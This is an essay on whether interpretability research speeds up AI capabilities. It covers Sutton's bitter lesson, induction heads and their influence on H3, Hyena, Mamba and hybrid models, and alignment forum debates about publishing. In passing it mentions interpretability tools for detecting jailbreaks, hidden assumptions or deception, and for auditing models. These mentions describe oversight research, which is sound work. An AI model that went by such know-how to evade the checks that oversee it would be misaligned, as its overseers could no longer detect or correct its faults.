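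Two decades after Deep Blue, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton. But Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He complains that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win without saying whether that means five years or a hundred. The timescale matters for the worry about interpretability because a finding could give AI companies an advantage for ten years before becoming obsolete. Sutton could still be right in that case, but the finding would have sped up AI during those years.

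### Hand-coded edges and a badly chosen stride

Built-in domain knowledge is human knowledge of a task that designers write into a system. Understanding of learned internals is knowledge of what a network has learned and how the network computes it.

A programmer who thinks that vision starts with edges can write an edge detector by hand. A standard version takes the brightness of each pixel in a 3×3 square, multiplies the left column by −1, −2 and −1, the middle column by 0, and the right column by 1, 2 and 1, and adds the results. If all nine pixels are equally bright, the total is 0. If the left and middle columns have brightness 10 and the right column has brightness 200, the total is 4 × 200 − 4 × 10 = 760, which indicates a vertical edge. The multipliers stay the same however many images the system processes. If recognising a cat depends on the texture of its fur, and the detector discards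 that texture, more data will not restore it.

Zeiler and Fergus, by contrast, noticed aliasing in a trained AlexNet and reduced the first layer's stride from 4 to 2. Suppose a filter responds to stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. As it slides across them, its response rises and falls every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the network computes the response only at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which are positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 within the repeating pattern. The samples therefore go through one cycle in 20 pixels, as they would for a broad pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, and the next layer can't distinguish the two patterns. In general, a stride of s pixels preserves only patterns that take more than 2s pixels to repeat. Reducing the stride to 2 lowered that limit from 8 pixels to 4.

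With the new stride, the network still learned its own filters, and it had more information to learn them from. The principle behind the repair also applies to sound and radio signals, so it is hardly knowledge about photographs in particular. Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge has little force here, because the repair left the method as simple as before and more data could still improve the filters.

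Researchers can also turn what they learn about a trained network's internals into built-in knowledge. Someone who found edge detectors in one network and permanently copied them into the next would be fixing part of the solution by hand. Deep Blue's developers did something similar when they studied lost games and added new chess features in response. Sutton's warning covers such cases, since he says that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how a system could make discoveries for itself. Whether the lesson applies to an interpretability finding therefore depends on how the researcher uses it.

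Sutton also accepts some built-in knowledge. Convolution reflects the human belief that a pattern in an image is worth detecting wherever it appears. Nielsen points out that the best image networks have typically relied on several ideas specific to images. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating particle physics on a grid, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Convolution and symmetries narrow the range of solutions that training has to search, but the solution is still found by training. Many changes that come from studying a network could do the same.

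Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes this case against people who cite the bitter lesson to dismiss interpretability. He thinks they are combining two other complaints: that engineers need results more than understanding, and that interpretability has contributed little to the major advances in AI. In their view, interpretability proposals are highly customised, so simple systems with more compute will eventually beat them. Potts accepts that customised proposals would lose in this way, but denies that interpretability proposals have to be customised.

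His example is how transformers keep track of word order. Attention alone treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words, so early transformers added numbers to each token to mark its absolute position in the text. A model trained only on texts of up to 1,000 tokens has never been trained on position 5,000, and more training on the same short texts would not change that. According to Potts, researchers identified such limitations and found better schemes by carefully studying the transformer and its learned representations. Those schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible.

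The example shows that a fix can be general and can make extra compute more useful. It is weaker evidence that examining trained networks led to the fix, because Potts does not say which study produced which scheme. Rotary encoding, one of the most widely used schemes, came from a mathematical requirement that attention should depend on the distance between two tokens. Potts also counts informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment as interpretability, which is a much broader definition than defenders of the bitter-lesson reply usually have in mind.

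### The complexity of minds

Near the end of the essay, Sutton makes a broader claim that is more relevant to interpretability. He writes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that these belong to an outside world of endless complexity, so designers should build in only methods that can find and capture it. The search for good approximations, he writes, should be "by our methods, not by us".

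Sutton was writing about what to put into a system, but somebody could extend his argument to the study of trained networks. It would go that a large network has absorbed much of the world's complexity, so an accurate account of what it has learned would be almost as complicated as the network itself. Because people can reason only with fairly short accounts, they will never understand the network well enough to redesign it, and should leave improvements to training.

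AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument without mentioning Sutton. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would be more than a billion times smaller than the model. It would leave out the unusual cases, which account for much of a model's performance and many of its risks. The commentary also describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

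These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will completely explain a large network. But developers can often improve a network without a complete explanation. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, but Zeiler and Fergus could describe its aliasing in a sentence and fix it by changing one number. The AI Frontiers commentary itself favours studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, which it compares to how meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

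The complexity argument is also an awkward defence for people who want interpretability to succeed for the sake of safety. AI Frontiers adds that if a paragraph could explain a model, developers might be able to simplify the model greatly and make it orders of magnitude more efficient. On this reasoning, spillover stays small only because interpretability fails. A partial success could also produce little spillover, for example a tool that detects deception but reveals nothing about how to compress the model, but the complexity argument gives no particular reason to expect that outcome.

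### Interpretability that learns

Sutton's advice to leave discovery to "our methods" could also apply to interpretability, if researchers trained a system to do the interpreting. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that anyone can download. An encoder reads the model's activations and, for each token, selects 16 concepts from the 32,768 it has learned. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, receives only the selected concepts and has to predict the text that follows. The right answers come from ordinary web text, so nobody has to label anything. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer plain-language questions, such as whether the model is assuming that a user is female.

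To check whether people could understand the concepts, Huang and colleagues automatically generated a description of each one and measured how well it predicted when the concept would be active. These scores improved as the training data grew from 18 million to 144 million tokens, but began to level off beyond about 100 million. Sparse autoencoders, which learn concepts by compressing and then reconstructing activations, did worse with little data, but with 50 active concepts per token they overtook the new method as the data grew. The decoder did better on questions about users. After 36 million tokens, it was about as accurate as a rival system that could read the activations directly.

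The results suggest that interpretability can improve with data, though only over an eightfold range. Huang and colleagues also had to repair the method by hand. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating, like the dead filters in AlexNet, until the researchers added a loss term that revived them.

*Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a post about the same project, recommends the approach as the one "most aligned with the bitter lesson" because it offers a natural way to improve the interpreter with more compute and data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes another learned method, in which one network turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic reports that the reconstructions become more accurate over training and the descriptions more informative.

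Other researchers build the concepts into the language model itself, which may resemble what Sutton warned against. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a concept module raised the model's loss by at most a fixed amount, and that the model still improved with additional compute. This is evidence against the idea that structure added for human benefit must hold back scaling. It also fits the reply's third premise, because the module did not lower the loss and may have raised it slightly.

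Learned interpretability methods weaken the objection that human analysts can't keep up with growing networks. They don't yet show that better explanations lead to better models, since Huang and colleagues used theirs to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and hidden assumptions. But if interpretability tools keep improving with compute, they may also become more useful to developers, and the bitter lesson would then be a reason to expect more spillover into capabilities. Goodfire, a company that wants to guide training by understanding what a model is learning, already claims in *Intentional design* that its approach is consistent with the lesson.

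### Whose knowledge is in a language model?

Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes two common readings of Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers seriously believe the hard reading.

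Sutton did not go as far as the hard reading, which says that scale is sufficient. If it were, interpretability could add nothing important, and the reply would follow almost automatically. The soft reading is much closer to his text, but it compares two ways of building systems and leaves open whether studying a trained network helps people find better general methods. Defenders of the reply therefore still need its second premise.

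Rogers also notes that Sutton was writing about researchers' knowledge, which leaves out the human knowledge in training data. A chess program can generate as many games as needed, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. A language model depends on text that people have already written, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Rogers argues that text generated by other models doesn't remove this dependence, because those models learned from people too. Generated text can provide more examples of what a summary looks like, but no new facts to summarise.

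Developers also train models on different mixtures of text and keep the mixtures that do best on selected benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the older AI practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. She concludes that language has no equivalent of the chess solution, and that better models will always need better human knowledge as well as better engineering.

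Her argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer. A model can then learn from its own attempts, much as a chess program learns from its own games. But people still have to choose the problems and write the code that checks the answers. Rogers also cites a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training on text.

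If Rogers is right, what the reply's first premise calls "data" includes a good deal of human insight. Her account also suggests a use for understanding trained networks. She observes that developers don't know which patterns a model has learned and which it has missed, so they can only fix individual faults as they appear. She wants more research on data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to its training examples, mainly because she thinks people should get credit for the knowledge they contribute. Developers could also use these methods to decide what data to add.

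In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton in the interview *Richard Sutton* whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation and can scale up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another knowledge-based approach that worked well for a while and then lost.

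When Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle. But he said that in practice researchers always get locked into the human-knowledge approach, and admitted that his psychological explanation for this was speculation. He made the same concession in 2019, with the same appeal to history. Sutton thinks language models may be the next human-knowledge approach to be overtaken. This is inconvenient for defenders of the reply, who treat these models as a success for the bitter lesson and take their best statistical evidence from them.

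Sutton also told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it makes that solution work well on new ones. When a network does generalise well, he credits researchers who kept adjusting things until they found something that worked. Patel objected that models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what those models had seen in training. His account of how researchers work agrees with the reply's second premise, that improvement comes mostly from trial and error. But on his account, researchers also do important work that better understanding might make easier.

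Patel then said he understood the lesson to mean that careful tuning by human researchers works but scales much worse than compute, and Sutton agreed. Patel pointed out that if AI systems did the research, the supply of researchers would grow along with compute, so detailed, hand-crafted work might become worthwhile again. Sutton was sceptical, because AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by doing without human knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. Nielsen likewise treats it as a heuristic and expects it to apply less as hardware progress slows. In Patel's scenario, if AI systems could inspect networks as well as human experts do, developers could use compute to understand those networks, and would no longer have to choose between compute and understanding.

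## Induction heads and the search for a replacement for attention, from 2022

In December 2022, researchers based mainly at Stanford University published H3, a language model design that replaces most or all of a transformer's attention layers with layers that need less computation. They drew on interpretability research that Anthropic had done with safety in mind. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research speeding up AI capabilities, which had until then been a mostly theoretical worry. Lawrence Chan replied in the comments that the paper should hardly change anyone's mind.

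### How an induction head works

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier token. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

Suppose that a text contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, another A. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict that B comes next:

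1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information from each token into the token after it. The activations at B now show that the token is B and also that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for earlier tokens that came directly after an A. The best match is B.
3. The induction head copies B and raises the probability that the model will output it.

The induction head needs the earlier head because B alone carries no information about the A that preceded it. A one-layer transformer therefore can't form this mechanism. With two layers, the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. For example, if an article mentions a "Tim Rice", the next "Tim" makes "Rice" more likely even if the name wasn't in the training data.

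Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. They argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

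Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training and ran more than 50,000 trials in which they disabled a single head. Every model with more than one layer went through a short phase, early in training, when induction heads formed and most of the in-context learning appeared. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning appeared at that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and they called their case preliminary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the principle of matching repeated text stays the same.

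Olsson and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer leading models so that people could find safety problems in them. They proposed no new design, and unlike Hochreiter or Zeiler and Fergus, they were not looking for a training fault to fix. H3 is therefore a better test of accidental spillover than any case in the record before 2015.

### The cost of comparing every pair of tokens

The compute needed for attention grows with n², where n is the number of tokens, while the compute needed for H3 grows with n log n. For a text of 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel, n² is about 4.3 billion. Using base 2, n log n is 65,536 × 16, or about 1.05 million, which is 4,096 times smaller. Doubling the length of this text multiplies n² by 4 and n log n by 2.125.

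These are growth rates, and actual savings are smaller. An H3 layer takes time proportional to d²n + dn log n, where n is the length of the text and d is the width of the network. The d²n term comes from multiplying by weights, which a transformer also has to do. When a text is much shorter than d, those multiplications take most of the time, and replacing attention saves little.

H3 uses state space models, a type of layer that engineers had applied successfully to audio and other long signals. Such a layer keeps a state x, which it updates at each step i using the input u, and computes an output y:

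xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

In practice x is a list of numbers and A is a grid of them, but this example uses a single number for each. With A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0, the inputs 4, 0, 0 give the outputs 4, 2, 1. With A = 1, the layer would hold the 4 indefinitely, as the constant error carousel does in an LSTM.

Each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, with the same weights for every text. A program can therefore process a whole training text as a single convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes in about n log n steps for a text of n tokens. To generate the next token, the model needs only its current state, whereas a transformer has to store and read the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The drawback is that a token's weight depends on how long ago it occurred and not on what it was.

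### What the recall tasks revealed

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models predicted text considerably worse than transformers. They took two small artificial tasks from the work on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, called associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then saw "a" again and had to answer 2.

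The table shows accuracy on these tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models with about 125 million weights. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. S4D and GSS (Gated State Spaces) are earlier state space models.

| Model | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
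|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to supply both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token. It then combines them as

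Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

SSM_shift is a state space model that shifts its contents by one place at each step, so it can provide the key of the previous token. SSM_diag is also a state space model, and it can hold information over the whole text.

In the sequence "a 2 … a", the first state space model records, at the token 2, that the previous token was "a". Multiplying this record by the value stores 2 in the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying the memory's output by the query retrieves 2. The first model's shift replaces the earlier head in the induction mechanism, and the multiplications do the matching.

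H3 without attention came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity, while GSS was 3.4 points behind. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues then trained such hybrids on 400 billion tokens, at sizes up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, while the public model GPT-Neo reached 5.7 at the same size. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because others trained GPT-Neo under different conditions.

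The hybrids also generated text faster. With 1.3 billion weights and prompts of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid produced 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. With prompts of 512 tokens the gap was smaller, at 1,980 to 1,340. Fu and colleagues also sped up training on long texts with FlashConv, a program that reorganises the Fourier transform to suit graphics processors and has nothing to do with interpretability.

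### How much H3 owed to interpretability

The LessWrong post quotes a sentence from an appendix to the H3 paper as evidence that interpretability research inspired H3. In that sentence, Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues for a sketch of how attention solves associative recall, so it concerns attention rather than H3. The paper's related work section and main text provide better evidence. In the former, Fu and colleagues write that mechanistic studies "informed the design of H3" and the choice of artificial tasks, and in the latter they present the layer as an answer to those tasks.

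H3 drew on other work too. Its queries, keys and values came from linear attention, a less computationally demanding form of attention published by others in 2020, and Fu and colleagues compared H3's multiplications to the gates in an LSTM. Associative recall was also an old task, which *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces to models of human memory from 1969 and to the Hopfield networks of 1982. The paper lists several neural networks that researchers had tested on the task between 2014 and 2017. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that this skill mattered for language models. Without that reason, somebody could still have tried the task on state space models, but it would have been one of many candidates.

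The hybrid's success owed even less to the new layer. GSS with two attention layers beat the transformer by 0.8 points, and the H3 hybrid beat it by 1.0, so most of the advantage was available without H3. Work on GSS had already shown that adding attention layers helped. The interpretability findings mattered most in the model without attention, where H3 improved on GSS by 3 points.

The toy tasks may have been the more valuable contribution because they took so little compute. Fu and colleagues trained networks of width 32 on 5,000 short sequences, which they went through 200 times. By the usual approximation for training compute, one such test of associative recall takes about ten million times less compute than training one of the language models in the table, so a developer can try many designs. Developers could use a finding about trained transformers to choose what to measure while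 they searched, whereas the reply's third premise treats understanding as separate from empirical search.

### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used recall tasks in this way in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using longer sequences and more possible tokens. The LessWrong post quotes a stronger acknowledgement, that the work "would not have been possible" without such research. That statement isn't in the acknowledgements of the April 2023 version, but the main text's account of the method leaves little doubt about the influence.

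Hyena generalises H3. It alternates long convolutions with multiplications by the input, and a small neural network generates the weights of each convolution, so the number of weights doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. Poli and colleagues tested several ways of generating the convolution weights on associative recall and kept the one that scored best. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, their two-layer model scored 97.2%, while H3 scored 0.6%. They also found that designs ranked in the same order on the tasks as they did by perplexity on the Pile. This doesn't always hold, since in the table above GSS did worse than S4D on both of Fu and colleagues' tasks but predicted web text slightly better.

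Hyena, with 355 million weights and 15 billion training tokens, reached a perplexity of 9.2 using 3.93 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A standard GPT-style transformer reached 9.1 using 4.77 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the two results count as equal, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.2. A smaller pair of models showed almost no gain. The gain comes entirely from avoiding comparisons between tokens, so it depends on the length of the text. Hyena became faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of attention, somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast, far below the ratio of n² to n log n, which is about 4,000 at that length.

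### Why perfect scores on the toy tasks were misleading

In December 2023, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion weights on the same data. They trained the transformer with a more modern recipe than that of the GPT-style baseline Hyena had matched, and used the same recipe for the other models. With about 360 million weights, the transformer reached a perplexity of 9.44 on the Pile, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3.

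To find the source of the gap, they sorted the tokens that the models had to predict. One group contained tokens that completed a pair from earlier in the same text, such as "Rice" after "Tim" when "Tim Rice" had already appeared, and only if the pair had been rare in training. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On this group, a transformer with 70 million weights did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

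A hint had already appeared in an appendix to the H3 paper. On a reading test in which the model fills a gap with a name from a news passage, H3 without attention scored 15.8% and the hybrid with attention scored 55.0%. Yet H3 and Hyena had both scored almost perfectly on tests of associative recall.

Arora and colleagues attributed the contradiction to the simplicity of those tests. The original task had one question, always at the end of the sequence, and used a small set of tokens. Real text may require several recalls at different places, with thousands of possible tokens. They therefore designed multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads a list of pairs and then answers several questions about them. Attention solved this with a width of 64 at every sequence length they tried, from 64 to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and similar models needed a width at least equal to the sequence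 length.

This is because their convolutions use the same weights for every text. A convolution can learn to retrieve the token ten positions back, but the matching word may be ten tokens back in one sentence and nine in the next. To cover every distance, the network needs more capacity as texts get longer. Attention avoids this problem because it searches by content.

If recall was the cause, a little attention in the right places should close the gap. Arora and colleagues took a plain convolutional model with about 360 million weights and added attention to three of its layers, in several versions:

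- With no attention, perplexity was 11.01.
- With attention at random tokens, it rose to 12.94.
- With attention only at tokens that had occurred earlier in the text, it fell to 9.54, almost level with the transformer's 9.44.
- With attention at all tokens in those three layers, it fell to 8.59, for 18% less computation than the transformer.

The failure of random placement is good evidence that the model needed help with recall in particular and not just extra attention.

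Arora and colleagues say they built on mechanistic interpretability, and it did give them their starting hypothesis. But they diagnosed the fault by sorting prediction errors, without examining weights or activations. Their results also show a risk in designing from a partial explanation. The account of induction heads was accurate enough to suggest a useful test, but designs that passed it still had most of the original weakness.

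### Based and Mamba

Several of the same researchers then asked whether a model could recall well without storing every past token. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) reports that it can, but only up to a point, and that models with a larger memory recalled more across many designs. Its new design, Based, combines ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens with linear attention over everything earlier. Linear attention keeps a running sum of the products of keys and values, so its memory stays the same size however long the text is. Developers can enlarge this memory for better recall or shrink it for faster generation.

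The 1.3-billion-weight version of Based generated text 24 times as fast as a model using FlashAttention-2. Much of the speedup came from new code for graphics processors. The interpretability findings influenced Based indirectly, through multi-query associative recall, a test of how much each design could remember.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao dealt differently with the problem of fixed weights in *Mamba* (2023), by letting the input affect how the state changes. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the version in Mamba-2, where the model multiplies the old state at each step by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input. In the earlier example, this number was A, and it was 0.5 for every token. Mamba-2 can instead compute a value near 1 at an unimportant word, which preserves the memory, and a value near 0 at the start of a new document, which clears it. The amount of computation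 still grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and Gu and Dao report improvements on real data with sequences of up to a million tokens.

Gu and Dao used a task based on induction heads, first as one of two toy problems to explain why a model needs to select what it remembers, and later as a test. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task on sequences of about a million. Interpretability research gave them an example and a benchmark, but the selection mechanism also continued Gu's work on state space models, which dates from 2020. In 2023, other groups were also trying to make similar layers depend on their input, and Mamba would probably have appeared at about the same time without the work on induction heads.

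### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

The LessWrong post predicted in 2023 that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that "this type of architecture" was unlikely to become the state of the art. The prediction has held up well for models without any attention. Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard design for large language models, and developers who adopted Mamba layers at scale have usually kept some attention layers.

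Hybrids have done much better. The Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01 in January 2025, with 456 billion weights and linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear followed in September and October, with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 family, also from October, includes models with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Alibaba used the same three-to-one ratio in the much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

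The main gain is in efficiency. If three layers in four keep a state of fixed size, the memory a model needs for past tokens falls by up to 75%. Moonshot AI reported that saving for Kimi Linear, along with generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens. It also reported somewhat better scores than a full-attention model trained the same way, so there may be a small gain in capability too. The savings on long texts can also make practical some uses that were previously too expensive, such as having a model work through a large collection of code.

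By contrast, MiniMax's next main model, M2, which came out in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. The developers explained that their hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks but had proved weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models. Similarly, H3 and Hyena had passed the early recall tests but then fallen short on real text.

It is therefore unclear whether the prediction was right about hybrids. H3's best version was a hybrid, and by early 2026 some of the strongest models with public weights had a similar structure. But the companies with the most capable closed models mostly don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are hybrids.

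Even if they have, interpretability deserves only part of the credit. Researchers were mixing in attention layers before H3, and the update rule in the linear layers of Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear goes back to 2021 work on linear attention, before the paper on induction heads. Interpretability's most durable contribution is the recall test. Fu and colleagues took a simpler version from the research on induction heads in 2022, and Moonshot AI still used multi-query associative recall to compare small versions of its layers in 2025.

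## How alignment researchers have argued over the reply

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They have argued about capability spillover since at least 2019, mostly in forum posts and comments. An early defence of interpretability resembled the bitter-lesson reply but did not mention Sutton.

### Olah's bet in 2019

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah commented that the account was pretty accurate. He thought developers could use interpretability to audit a trained model and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. He also thought researchers could use it to design models deliberately, improving them by understanding why they work instead of trying many techniques and keeping what scores well.

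Hubinger wrote that interpretability research would probably speed up capabilities. Olah thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tests many candidate designs and keeps the best. If deliberate design works better, capabilities advance faster, but researchers also get used to understanding their models, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If automated search works better, interpretability doesn't speed up capabilities, and developers can still use it to audit models. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

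In the comments, Olah called automated search and existing practice "formidable competitors". He expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it accelerated capabilities, and said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be accelerating them. His best example of interpretability improving capabilities was a study of the checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks produce. He thought even that study did more to get models to do what people intended than to raise benchmark scores.

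A forum user called Raemon worried that opaque methods might never reach general intelligence, but that moderately well-understood designs could reach it without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. He added that interpretability opens up new routes to advanced AI that are easier to align. If one of these turned out to be the fastest route, even developers who ignored safety would take it.

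Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Raemon's worry required too many assumptions. He argued that in most of science and engineering, people get things to do what they want by understanding how those things work, so better understanding should help by default. Raemon still gave moderate probability to the idea that some understanding could be more dangerous than none.

Another commenter found a weakness in the bet. If some researchers produce explanations and others run experiments, the explanations could reduce the number of designs the experimenters need to try. The experimenters would then find better models sooner, before anyone understood them. Search would still find the better models, but interpretability would have made it faster. Fu and colleagues later did something similar when they used research on induction heads to choose tests for H3. In such cases, capabilities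 advance faster without the change in research culture that Olah hoped would compensate.

### Disagreement over publishing in 2023

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but he expected that if it succeeded enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first. He thought they would need to stop publishing before then and share results only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance the frontier. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

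A user called 1a3orn replied that secrecy would do more harm than people assumed. If interpretability depends on one big insight, a small group might find it in private, but if it depends on software tools, those improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and change them. 1a3orn expected open tools to increase capabilities, but would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if everybody could easily inspect their models. This defence of open research doesn't depend on the bitter-lesson reply, because 1a3orn accepts that spillover will happen and argues that the benefits are worth it.

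In their April 2023 post, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed about the size of the risk and what to do about it. Richard, who gave only his first name, wanted to publish almost everything and considered many other concerns more pressing. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability methods make a network worse at its task. He also thought mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers for either safety or capabilities.

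Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought the field had not yet had much effect on capabilities or alignment, mostly because researchers weren't very good at it yet. He was concerned about direct effects like those of the induction heads research, but considered indirect effects too hard to track. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, since most work that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Soares repeated that he would like a large interpretability community that shared its research internally but not with the rest of the world.

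### The bitter lesson as a defence

Chan explicitly cited Sutton's lesson in his comment on the H3 case, writing that it "applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks". Earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but as far as he knew, none of the resulting methods had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Another user asked about exceptions besides attention. The answer listed residual connections, better ways to encode word positions, and layer normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation that doesn't depend on the other examples in a batch.

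Together with attention, these exceptions make up much of the transformer. Developers abandon the attempts that fail and reuse the successful ones in every later model, so Chan's generalisation can be true of nearly all attempts and still leave out some of the most important ones. The exceptions did not all come from interpretability, but residual connections and normalisation both followed earlier research on how signals travel through networks. That is some evidence against expecting spillover to be small.

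In another discussion, a commenter argued that successful interpretability tools would work as debugging tools, which are known to speed up development in fields such as computer graphics. Someone else challenged the commenter to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency had decisively influenced. This person thought the record showed almost no spillover, and proposed measuring a model's general capabilities and its safety before and after each intervention to see which improved.

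One reply suggested Hyena, provided that the gains promised in its paper held up, but its advantage over transformers did not last. The LSTM meets the challenge if "transparency" includes Hochreiter's study of error signals, though the challenger was probably thinking of more recent work. Potts has since listed more improvements, including one to vision transformers, but he claims only that interpretability led to them, and the challenge required more than that.

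The proposed test would work for a safety method that directly makes a model more capable, but it would miss findings that other people use later. For example, it would have recorded no capability gain from the paper on induction heads, although that paper influenced H3 within a year.

Sutton's bitter lesson came up again in October 2024, in the comments on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. One commenter did not think anyone had used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The commenter expected interpretability to become helpful as it improved, but wasn't sure it would be more useful than working on capabilities directly, because mechanistic understanding "has historically underperformed as a research strategy". When asked where this judgement came from, the commenter cited the bitter lesson.

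Citing the bitter lesson adds little evidence, because Sutton's examples are about building human knowledge into AI systems. The conclusion is also too weak to support the reply. If other research improves models more per dollar, AI companies have little reason to fund interpretability to improve capabilities, which answers one suspicion in the original post. But alignment researchers would still do the work for safety, and the companies could use any helpful findings for free.

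### Tools too weak to help anyone

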